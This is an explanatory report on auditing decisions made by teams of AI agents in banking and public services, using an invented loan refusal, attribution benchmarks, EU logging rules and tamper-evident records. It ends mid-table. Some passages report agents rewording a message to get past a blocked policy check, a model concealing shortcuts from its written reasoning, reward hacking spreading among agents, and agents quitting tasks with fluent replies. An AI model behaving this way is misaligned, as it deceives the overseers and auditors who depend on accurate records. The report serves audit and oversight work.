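# Auditing decisions made by teams of AI agents in banking, medicine and government services

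## What an audit of a decision by several agents has to establish

An audit of an automated decision examines, after the event, how a system reached an outcome for a particular person, whether the outcome followed the rules that applied, and who has to answer for it. Banks have long examined their statistical credit models this way. Some banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies now use several AI agents for one decision, such as a loan, a treatment approval or a benefit, and methods that suited a single model no longer cover the whole decision.

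### How a team of agents arrives at a decision

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. The model itself only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request, for instance to search a credit file, open a tax return or send a message. The software around the model executes the request and returns the result as more text for the model to work from. Each request is a tool call, and an agent may make dozens of them before it finishes.

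A team is two or more agents that pass work to one another and together produce one decision. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, a finding or an instruction to another. Most handoffs are messages, and the receiving agent usually has only what the message contains. If the sender left something out, the receiver will not notice unless it goes back to the original documents. Many teams have a coordinating agent (engineers often say "orchestrator"), which splits up the task, chooses which agent works next and gathers the results. In simpler teams, ordinary software fixes the order in which the agents work in advance.

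A conventional credit-scoring model is a formula, fitted to past loans, that turns a fixed list of inputs into a score. An auditor who has the inputs and the right version of the formula can recompute the score. Little of this applies to a team of agents. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of multi-agent systems, describes specialised agents that divide up a task while they are working on it. They therefore determine the path to the decision only during the run. One loan application may pass through three agents, while another with an illegible payslip may pass through five.

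The agents may also handle the same application differently on different days. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small change of wording in an early message can alter what a later agent looks up. Raza and colleagues list this lack of repeatability among the obstacles to compliance auditing.

It is also hard to tell where in the team the decision was made. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) points out that a single model's decision is one call to the model, so an auditor can capture everything that went into it as one unit. In a team, one agent fetches documents, another draws conclusions from them and a coordinating agent turns the conclusions into an outcome. The auditor has to find out which document contributed which factor, and how much. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a mortgage application in which four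 agents assess credit, verify income, value the property and underwrite the loan. Each keeps a thorough record of its work in its own database. But nothing in the four databases links the second agent's income check to the first agent's preliminary figure, so an auditor who has all four still has to guess how one finding led to the next.

### How far organisations use agents

The best recent figures on the use of agents come from a survey of British financial firms. The Bank of England ran it with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises firms' conduct, and presents it in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most use them to support human decisions. Some 46% let agents act within set rules, 22% have agents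 that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% allow broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the coming year for sensitive activities such as approving outcomes for customers.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that 52% of financial firms worldwide were adopting agents in some form, with 23% past the pilot stage. These percentages include firms that use agents singly as well as in teams, so the share using teams must be smaller.

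Bankers expect humans to have a smaller part in decisions. In a survey of 300 banking leaders, 76% expected autonomous credit and risk decisions at scale by 2031, while 18% had fully working governance processes for AI (Gibson, 2026, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*). Only 10% said that their banks already use AI in that way (EconoTimes, 2026, *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*). SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI software to banks, sponsored the survey, so its forecasts are probably too high. The 10% is still well above the 2% of British firms that reported agents with broad autonomy.

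Evidence for medicine and government is thinner than for banking. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026), an opinion piece by two consultants, puts the share of health systems that have deployed agents at 3%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that the US federal government's inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI in 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total. The inventory covers AI of every kind, not only agents.

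For now, a system in finance typically prepares a decision and a person approves it. The value of that approval depends on how much time the person has to review the decision. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026).

### An invented loan refusal

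In this invented example, a US bank uses a team of six agents to handle loan applications, and a loan officer has to sign off on the result. One of the bank's rules is that an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, may not exceed 40%. An applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,900 a month on debts. The true ratio is 38%, which is within the limit, but the bank refuses the loan.

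| Contributor | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent | Extract the figures from the applicant's papers | Dropped a payslip for $500 |
| Income agent | Add up monthly income | Correctly added the figures it had received, and got $4,500 |
| Fraud agent | Look for signs of fraud | Issued a warning, which never reached the decision agent |
| Policy agent | Apply the bank's lending rules | Held a ratio of 42.2% against the limit of 40% |
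| Checking agent | Compare the income figure with the tax return | Did not make the comparison |
| Decision agent | Turn the findings into an outcome | Proposed a refusal |
| Loan officer | Review the proposal and sign it off | Approved the refusal after 12 seconds |

The ratio of 1,900 / 4,500 is wrong, although no agent miscalculated. The income agent's sum is right for the payslips it had, and the policy agent applied the correct limit to the figure it received. An auditor who inspected either agent alone would find no fault. The error entered before the income agent began, and it remained because a check that should have caught it was not run.

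The decision agent never received the fraud warning, so the warning played no part in its proposal. If it had arrived, the bank might have refused the loan for a different reason or asked for more documents. It would therefore be premature to conclude that the applicant would have received the loan if the payslip had not been missing.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with the rules and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against the rules and assigning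 responsibility.

The bank can order an audit after a complaint arrives, but the system must already have been auditable when it made the decision. If the software kept no trace of which payslips the document agent passed on, even the most capable auditor will not recover the missing $500 from the team's records, and may never learn that the error began at that step. Nian and colleagues conclude that a system of agents cannot be accountable unless it is auditable, which seems right. But an auditable system is not necessarily accountable. A bank could keep perfect records that nobody ever opens, or open them and correct nothing. In law and politics, accountability usually also means that somebody has to explain the decision and bear the consequences, and no property of the software can guarantee that.

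### The questions an auditor answers

Nian and colleagues list five questions: what happened, in what context, whether the system complied, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They tie each question to a condition the system has to meet. A sixth question, what caused the outcome, needs separate treatment because, in a team, the step that broke a rule may not be the one that changed the result.

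An audit has to establish which actions the agents took that bear on the rules, including tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs. The contents of these actions matter as much as the fact that they occurred. Knowing that the document agent sent the income agent a message is of little use to an auditor who cannot see which payslips were in it.

Context can change the meaning of an action. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. Both actions look ordinary, but a policy check had blocked the agent's first attempt, the agent had reworded the message and tried again, and a human had approved the second version. Without that history, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. In the loan case, the officer's approval looks like proper oversight until the auditor sees that it took only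 12 seconds.

An audit may find that the system kept the rules, that it broke them, or that the evidence doesn't allow a verdict. Before the event, the bank had given the checking agent a duty to compare the income figure with the tax return, and the agent failed in that duty. An auditor can conclude this only if the record would have shown the comparison had it taken place. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell a skipped check from an unrecorded one. The officer's case is less clear. The bank required a sign-off and got one, but whether 12 seconds was enough depends on whether the rule required a signature or a review.

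Cause is harder to establish than compliance. The income agent followed every rule and still passed on the error. The document agent left out the payslip, and the checking agent did not compare the income with the tax return. Both omissions look like causes, because the ratio would have been 38% with the payslip, and the comparison would probably have exposed the gap. Correcting either one might have changed the decision, unless the fraud warning had then led to a refusal anyway. The auditor cannot settle this from the record alone, and has to restore the run to an earlier point, change one step and let the team continue. This test has to be repeated because the outcome may also vary by chance.

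An audit also has to establish who is responsible for the result. An agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the audit has to trace responsibility to people and organisations, and the trail often breaks before it reaches them. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses an outside supplier's component to fetch sensitive data. The log, which contains only what the software recorded while running, includes the second agent's name but not the first's.

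Even when the chain is intact, the parties disagree about who should be responsible at the end of it. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution. Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers agreed, and both groups most often preferred to decide case by case. Deciding case by case is convenient for a firm before anything has gone wrong, but it does little to help an applicant find out whom to write to.

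All of these answers depend on reliable evidence, so an auditor needs to know who could have altered the records after the complaint came in. The auditor also needs to be particularly careful with the agents' own explanations. If the decision agent wrote that it proposed refusal because the ratio was too high, that explanation is also text generated by a language model and may not match what drove the proposal. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of agents that trade in financial markets, recommends treating an agent's narrative as a claim to test against the records.

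### Who asks, and in what order the auditor works

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The customer complains, a branch loan officer escalates the complaint, and the risk and compliance teams open an internal review. Outside scrutiny may follow.

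Each of these parties needs something different from the same facts. The refused applicant wants to know the reason and whether it was true, and a single sentence about a missing payslip would serve them well. Internal audit, the department that examines the bank's work for its board, has to find out how many other applications lost a payslip in the same way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* aims to trace a fault both to the agent that introduced it and to every decision the fault affected.

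A supervisor, the public authority that oversees banks, cares less about one applicant than about whether the bank is in control of its systems. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks questions of this kind, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). A court gets involved last, if at all, and has to decide who owed what to whom. The opposing party will attack every gap in the evidence.

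Audits follow much the same order whoever requests them. The auditor first secures the records before anyone can change or delete them, then puts the events in sequence, including messages that should have arrived but did not. The auditor next tests which step changed the outcome, and only then compares each agent's and person's actions with their duties and divides the responsibility. The bank gives the applicant an explanation last, because until the cause is known it could only repeat the decision agent's account of it.

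## Why reading the logs is not enough

An auditor who has secured the records may still not learn enough by reading them from start to finish. For most teams of agents, the records are a log that engineers usually keep to help them find bugs, and even a very long log can lack what an auditor needs.

In the loan example, suppose the bank's log contains every message the agents wrote, the names of the tools they called and the time of each event.

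| Contributor | What the log contains | What an auditor cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent | A list of payslips that add up to $4,500 | Whether the applicant had handed in another payslip |
| Income agent | A monthly income of $4,500 | Whether the list of payslips was complete |
| Fraud agent | A warning | Whether any other agent received it |
| Policy agent | A ratio of 42.2% and a limit of 40% | Whether the income behind the ratio was right |
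| Checking agent | No comparison with the tax return | Whether the agent skipped the comparison or the software failed to record it |
| Decision agent | A proposal to refuse because the ratio is too high | Whether the ratio was what drove the proposal |
| Loan officer | An approval after 12 seconds | What the officer looked at |

Someone who reads this whole log will find nothing odd in the arithmetic. The $500 payslip isn't in the log, so the reader has no reason to look for it.

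### What the agents received

Many logs record what the agents wrote but not the input they were responding to. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this omission matters. The researchers built TraceElephant, a benchmark (a set of test cases with agreed answers) of 220 failed runs from three systems. Two are teams of agents, and the third is a single agent with tools. For each step, the researchers recorded the complete input, including instructions and messages from other agents, along with the output and the raw results from tools. They also kept metadata such as each agent's configuration and the design of the whole system. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined here as the point at which the failure became inevitable.

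A language model that could browse the full record identified the right agent in 66% of the runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and metadata, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The missing inputs caused most of the drop, since removing them alone lowered the figure for the step to 19%.

Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an older benchmark whose records contain only the agents' outputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of its 184 failures, a developer cannot reliably work out from those records what went wrong. They reran the original system for one of these cases to recover the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

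The missing payslip is ambiguous in the same way. The upload may have failed, so the document agent never received it, or the agent may have received it and left it out. The bank would have to repair a different component in each case, and a different supplier might be responsible.

Even 66% and 30% are probably too favourable for an audit, because the model in that test had the correct answer to the task the agents had failed. Without it, the model's scores fell to 59% and 26%. An auditor reviewing a loan refusal usually starts without the correct answer too. Nobody at the bank knows that the true ratio is 38% until someone recalculates it from the payslips.

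### Faults between agents and steps that never happened

Even with a fuller log of each agent's work, the auditor still has to find faults that lie between agents. The best-known early catalogue of these faults is MAST (2025), which sorts failures in more than 1,600 runs of agent teams into 14 kinds, including faults in team design, coordination and checking the result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, concludes from MAST that poor coordination and poor design do as much harm as mistakes by an individual model. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which teams failed at 41% to 86.7% of benchmark tasks, largely for such reasons. These rates go out of date quickly as models improve, but the kinds of fault should last longer because even a better model cannot use a message it never received.

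Coordination faults are hard to see in a log because they often consist of something that did not happen. For example, a log may contain a fraud agent's warning but no entry showing that the warning failed to reach the decision agent. An auditor will notice the gap only by comparing what the decision agent should have received with what it did receive.

Single agents also leave tasks unfinished. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that handle airline bookings and retail orders in a simulation. Each run was judged by the final state of the company's database, not by how the conversation went. Of 596 failed runs by one model, only 66 contained an action that made success impossible. In the other 530, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer over to a human, with no error message and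 often with a fluent closing reply.

Such transcripts look much like those of successful runs. When Naagarajan and Streif had a language model estimate how likely each run was to have failed, its estimates ranked the runs no better than chance. A simpler test, which measured how far a run's wording departed from that of successful runs, did little better. It had worked well on earlier runs in which a different model played the customer, so its success depended on which model played that role. The agent's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, predicted failure better. But ordinary logs do not contain these activations, and a bank that uses a model hosted by an outside supplier usually cannot see them.

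### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can leave out what actually led to the action. An auditor who wants to know why the decision agent proposed a refusal may therefore miss the cause by reading only this text, which is often the most readable part of the log.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but it did not take correspondingly fewer of them. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought that its behaviour had improved a great deal.

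The figures show that the way a developer trains a model can weaken the link between what the model writes and what it does. A bank that uses a hosted model normally cannot check whether this has happened. The figures come from a single training run with an unusual mistake in it, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a lender's agents conceal their reasons.

Reasoning can also be unreliable without any such penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) checked models' solutions step by step for obviously invalid deductions that helped a model reach its answer and that the model never acknowledged. Newer models may do this less than those of early 2025. Even so, an auditor can't assume that an explanation is true just because each sentence seems to follow from the last.

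Automated log readers depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three language models 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game, each with one error that researchers had planted. The models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs. After Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning, the scores dropped by 42 to 46 points. In these runs the agent stated its mistake, for instance by declaring a book ready to be placed before it had found one. The three models would have had little evidence of the mistake if the agent had not stated it.

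### Influence that a single run cannot reveal

An agent may also act because of something it saw another agent do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

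The log of one such agent might contain the teammate's message and, further down, the agent's own cheat, but nothing in it would mark the message as the cause. Vaid could identify the influence because the experiments included agents that had not seen a teammate cheat. In the loan case, the checking agent may have skipped the tax return because of another agent's message, or it may have skipped it anyway, and the log would look the same either way. To find out, the auditor has to replay the team's work many times with and without the message and compare the results. No one knows how often this kind of influence affects decisions in banks or hospitals.

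### Careful readers disagree

Suppose now that the log is complete and the auditor has plenty of time. Two competent people may still come to different conclusions.

Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for finding the agent and the step responsible for a team's failure. Its 184 failures come from 127 teams, some designed by hand and some assembled by an algorithm. Three annotators needed about 84 hours to label them, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases. In the original study, the best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

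Better records reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. In the first round of annotation for TraceElephant, the annotators had full inputs, and their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Three auditors could agree on every fact in the loan file and still name three different contributors, partly because definitions of the decisive step differ. Who&When uses the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If approval was the right outcome for the loan, that mistake is the document agent's dropping of the payslip. Chen and colleagues choose a later step where another agent had the job of catching the mistake, so their definition identifies the checking agent. Naagarajan and Streif look for the first action after which success is no longer possible. The bank could have corrected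 the ratio at any time until the loan officer signed, so under their definition the sign-off is the decisive step.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there can be several legitimate answers to the question of which step caused a failure. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, the researchers interviewed and tested three experts, then hired them to examine 289 runs independently. The experts judged every step, explained each fault they found and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Often they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expected the team to search the web first, while another thought it reasonable to start by writing code.

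In and colleagues drew several answers from the same language model and found that they covered much of the range of expert opinion. They conclude that models had scored badly on earlier benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. This probably explains some of the low scores, but it cannot explain all of them, because the step-level score on TraceElephant rises from 19% to 30% when the model receives the missing inputs, even though the accepted answers stay the same.

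MP-Bench is useful to auditors because it ranks steps by how many experts objected to them. A step that all three experts marked is a fairly safe finding, while a step that only one marked is open to dispute. A bank can settle some of these disputes in advance by writing down the agents' duties. The experts had to imagine what a good run would have looked like, but an auditor with a written duty can check whether the agent fulfilled it. For example, the checking agent had a duty to compare the income figure with the tax return, so a missing comparison is a breach whatever the ideal loan process would be.

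### How much the newer scores are worth

Automated methods for reading logs have improved a great deal since 2025, and a bank might hope to use them in place of human readers. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model trace which steps relied on which others, then pick the decisive step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the run to a language model and trains a smaller network to rank the steps from that model's internal activations. Both papers test their methods on Who&When and its much larger successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026), which contains 12,326 failed runs.

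| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best methods in the original 2025 study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When | Jin and colleagues | Not tested | 33.3% to 45.4%, depending on the type of team |
| TraceElephant | Jin and colleagues | Not tested | 27.0% to 35.7%, depending on the system |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
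| Who&When Pro, 1,251 text runs | Jin and colleagues | Not tested | 91.4% |

The scores on Who&When Pro are far higher than the rest, likely because its failures come from planted errors. The researchers replay a successful run exactly up to some point, insert an error there and let the run continue. They then know for certain where the error is, which annotators of natural failures cannot know. But planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

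Xu and Gao found strong evidence that the faulty steps in some runs in Who&When Pro can be recognized from their wording alone. Two of its text-based systems record the agents' reasoning. For these, Xu and Gao built a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time. It found 100% of the faulty steps in one system and 95% in the other from the reasoning alone. The words it relied on most in the first system included "already", "so" and "now". The classifier cannot check whether a step contradicts an earlier one, so a high score on these runs does not prove that a method checks for contradictions.

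Xu and Gao then trained two small language models on the first system's answers, and both scored close to 100%. In that system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without this training lost no more than 9. The trained models had evidently learned to find where the reasoning stops.

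Jin and colleagues also trained their network on runs from Who&When Pro, then tested it on other runs from the same benchmark. In their comparison, the best language model without such training reached 63.6%. Xu and Gao did not test this network, and its score of 91.4% may reflect real skill. But the method's best score on natural failures in the table is 45.4%, so it would be rash to expect a score near 91.4% on a bank's own files.

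A comparison on a third benchmark, AFTraj, supports the same conclusion. AFTraj mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and a classifier that sees only the words of the current step both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%), which are the kind that agents in a bank make.

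Where the marked step falls in a run can also inflate a method's score. On three sets of customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif scored a rule that always names the last step, without reading the log. It was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of the runs, more often than any method they tested. Most of these failures were omissions, which don't happen at any particular step, so the researchers had by convention marked the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. The rule did hardly better than chance on the failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay.

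*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the 67% to 96% as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general, which is too broad. On Who&When, the best rule that relies on position and reads nothing scores only 12% for teams designed by hand and 16% for those assembled by an algorithm. Deng and colleagues reached 52.7% there, well beyond what position can explain. However, in the study that introduced Who&When, the best result on one of the benchmark's two halves was lower than the score from always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting, for every method, how far it exceeds the best rule that reads nothing. A bank choosing a product should ask its supplier for that number.

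Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by how much correcting the chosen step raises the run's chance of success, rather than by whether it matches an agreed answer. Forcing a strong model to pick the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. In the loan file, the last step is the officer's approval. Naming that step would be defensible under one of the definitions above, but it would not help the bank find the payslip.

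### What reading can do

Fuller logs and better methods of reading them both help a great deal. Without new runs or replay, Deng and colleagues found the exact step in Who&When far more often than the original study's methods did, and their method came within three steps of the accepted answer in 71.7% of cases. On the runs of one system in TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues had the right step among their top five in 78%. An auditor can realistically test five candidates, but not several hundred. A method that is wrong about half the time can therefore save a lot of work, provided that auditors take care not to treat its first answer as the finding, since a model that has to name a culprit will usually name one.

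Reading the logs may be enough to find simple breaches of a rule. If a bank forbids its agents to email applicants' data to outside addresses, an auditor can check a complete list of tool calls and their contents to see whether any agent did. The auditor can find a payment made without the required approval, or an agent that applied a limit of 45% instead of 40%, in the same way. The log records these breaches directly, so the auditor does not have to work out what caused what, but does need some assurance that nobody has altered the entries.

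In the loan file, an auditor could confirm from the log alone that the policy agent used the correct limit and that the officer approved the refusal within 12 seconds. An auditor who checked only whether the bank had applied its 40% limit would accept the refusal.

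## What to record while the agents work, and how to protect the record

To avoid the gaps in its log, the bank needs an audit record, which is designed in advance to answer an auditor's questions and protected against alteration. General law gives only a rough idea of what it should contain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems in many sectors, and no sector's own rules apply as widely. The bank in the example is American, so the Act would apply to it only if its decisions were used in the EU.

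Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help its provider and deployers monitor it (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and deployers are the organisations that use it. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months (*Article 19*, activemind.legal), and so must deployers (*Article 26*, European Commission). Banks under EU financial law keep the logs with the documents that law already requires them to hold.

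The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Many web pages still give August 2026 as the start date.

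These rules cover systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduces a team of agents in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from the logging duties for years, although replacing an agent might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

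The articles leave several questions about teams of agents unanswered. They don't specify whether six agents count as one "AI system" or six. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It gives a lender no guidance on handoffs, linking one agent's log to another's, or protecting logs from alteration. Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, which may exclude logs kept by the supplier of a hosted model. The Digital Omnibus does use the term "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the kinds of system that a certification body may assess.

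Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

Nian and colleagues turn their five audit questions into conditions that an organisation can measure.

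| Condition | Measures | How the bank's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details kept for each | It shows that the document agent sent a message, but not which payslips were in it |
| Coverage of the whole run | Share of phases in the record, including retries, approvals and handoffs; number of steps or amount of time missing | It doesn't show whether the checking agent ever started |
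| Decidable rules | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record; delay between a breach and the moment the record reveals it | It shows that a check took place, but not against what |
| Attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | It names the agent that opened a file, but not who assigned the task |
| Integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record | Someone could change the officer's 12 seconds to 12 minutes unnoticed |

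A single measure of completeness can hide a serious gap. Suppose ten actions matter in a run, and the software records all ten but keeps only two of the five details needed to understand each one. The record then covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the details. A record that covers 90% of the phases may be missing one short step or a thousand steps.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a skipped check looks the same as an unrecorded one under their measure of phases. They suggest adding explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. These markers would show in the bank's record whether the checking agent had started, and whether it had finished without opening the tax return.

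In Nian and colleagues' framework, a run counts as auditable if its record meets thresholds that the organisation chooses. They give no guidance on how high to set these thresholds, so a bank could make its system count as auditable just by setting them low. They also haven't yet used the framework for a complete audit of a deployed system.

### How one missing field can block a verdict

The condition on rules determines which fields the record needs. It concerns rules that software can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Even for a rule this simple, the record may not show whether the agents followed it.

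Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if the record of all the steps that bear on it contains every detail needed to decide it. If one of these details is missing, the rule is undecidable, however many events the software has recorded.

To confirm that an agent followed the rule "income must be checked against a second source", an auditor needs the income figure, the identity of the second source, the figure in that source, the result of the comparison and the time it was made. If the bank's record has a field for "income check completed", with the time and the figures, but none for the source, an agent that checked payslips against a tax return would leave the same kind of entry as one that read the same payslips twice. The auditor couldn't confirm compliance for any applicant, and more entries in the same format would not help.

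The missing field also makes it impossible to check any other rule that depends on it. The bank could not show that the second source was recent enough, or that it came from someone other than the applicant.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from what "needed" means. It is also a little too strict for practical use, because an auditor can sometimes prove a breach with less. If a complete list of tool calls showed that the checking agent never opened the tax return, the auditor could prove that it had not made the comparison, even without a field for the source. But if the agent had opened the tax return, the auditor could not use the list to prove that it had compared the figures.

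A bank should therefore write down its agents' duties first and use them to decide which fields to record. If it adds a field after a complaint, only later applicants benefit. This method does not cover rules that require a judgement, such as whether the officer's 12 seconds amounted to a review.

### The record of one handoff

In this invented example, the $500 disappeared in the handoff from the document agent to the income agent. A good audit record of that handoff might contain the following.

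| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The document agent, with its version number | Finding other applications that the same version handled |
| For whom | The bank, for this loan application, with the identity of whoever assigned the task | Tracing the work back to an organisation |
| Model and prompt version | The model's exact version and settings, and the version of its standing instructions | Restoring the same conditions for a replay |
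| Full input | The instructions and all the payslips received, which add up to $5,000 | Confirming that the $500 payslip arrived |
| Sources relied on | References to the payslips used, which add up to $4,500 | Identifying the payslip that the agent left out |
| Output | The list sent to the income agent, which adds up to $4,500 | Comparing what went in with what came out |
| Rule applied | The task of extracting the figures from the applicant's papers | Judging whether the omission was a breach |
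| Approval | "None needed at this step" | Telling an unnecessary approval from a missing one |
| Receipt | Confirmation that the income agent received the list | Detecting messages that never arrived |

An auditor with this record can see from the input and output that the payslip arrived and that the document agent left it out. The bank therefore knows to repair the document agent, not the upload. The record does not show why the agent omitted the payslip.

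If the software records both the sending and the receipt of every message, auditors can easily see whether the fraud agent's warning has a matching receipt. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system with such receipts, designed mainly for teams of machines in factories. Every message in that system also cites the earlier messages that its sender acted on.

Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission by the author that one message led to another. This gives a language model's citations too much weight, because its list of sources can be as unreliable as its written reasoning. The model's full input is stronger evidence, because the surrounding software can copy it without relying on the model. However, it shows only what information the agent could have used, not which parts it did use.

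*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed format for audit records, recommends that a separate component write the entries wherever agents have a verified identity, because an agent that keeps its own record could omit or change information. For high-risk systems, it calls for one entry before any action that changes something outside the system or any handoff of work to another agent, and a second entry to record the result. An approval recorded only after the action does not prove that anyone gave it in time.

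### Protecting the record

The applicant must be able to trust a record that the bank keeps. Four measures build on one another, each making it harder to alter the record unnoticed.

The bank can start with append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents old ones from being deleted or reordered. This protects the record from accidents and from tampering by ordinary users. But the storage software enforces these limits, so an administrator who controls it may be able to get around them.

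A hash chain makes changes detectable even then. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a record of any length into 256 bits, and changing one character of the record produces a completely different result. Each new record contains the hash of the one before it:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1))

Here, record(N − 1) is the whole previous record, including the hash it contains. In Sharif's format, the software first puts the record into a standard form, because an extra space would otherwise change the hash. If someone changes the officer's 12 seconds to 12 minutes, the hash of that record no longer matches the hash in the next record. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute every later record. Someone with full control over the storage could do that quickly. They could also delete records from the end of the chain, because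 no later record would reveal the loss.

Digital signatures make this kind of rewriting harder. The component that writes a record signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for altered records. But if the bank holds all the keys, it can still sign a new version of the whole history.

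To prevent that, the bank can regularly give outsiders a single hash that summarises all the records so far. The usual method, a Merkle tree, hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. In Du and Chen's system, the machine vendor, the software provider, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold this final hash. A bank could send it to its outside auditor and its supervisor. If the bank later rewrote or deleted a record, its records would no longer produce the hash the outsiders hold. Outsiders can't read anything about an applicant from the final hash. The bank can prove that one record belongs to a set of a million by supplying only about 20 other hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one.

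| Protection | What it prevents or exposes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Deletion or reordering by ordinary users | An administrator gets around the storage software |
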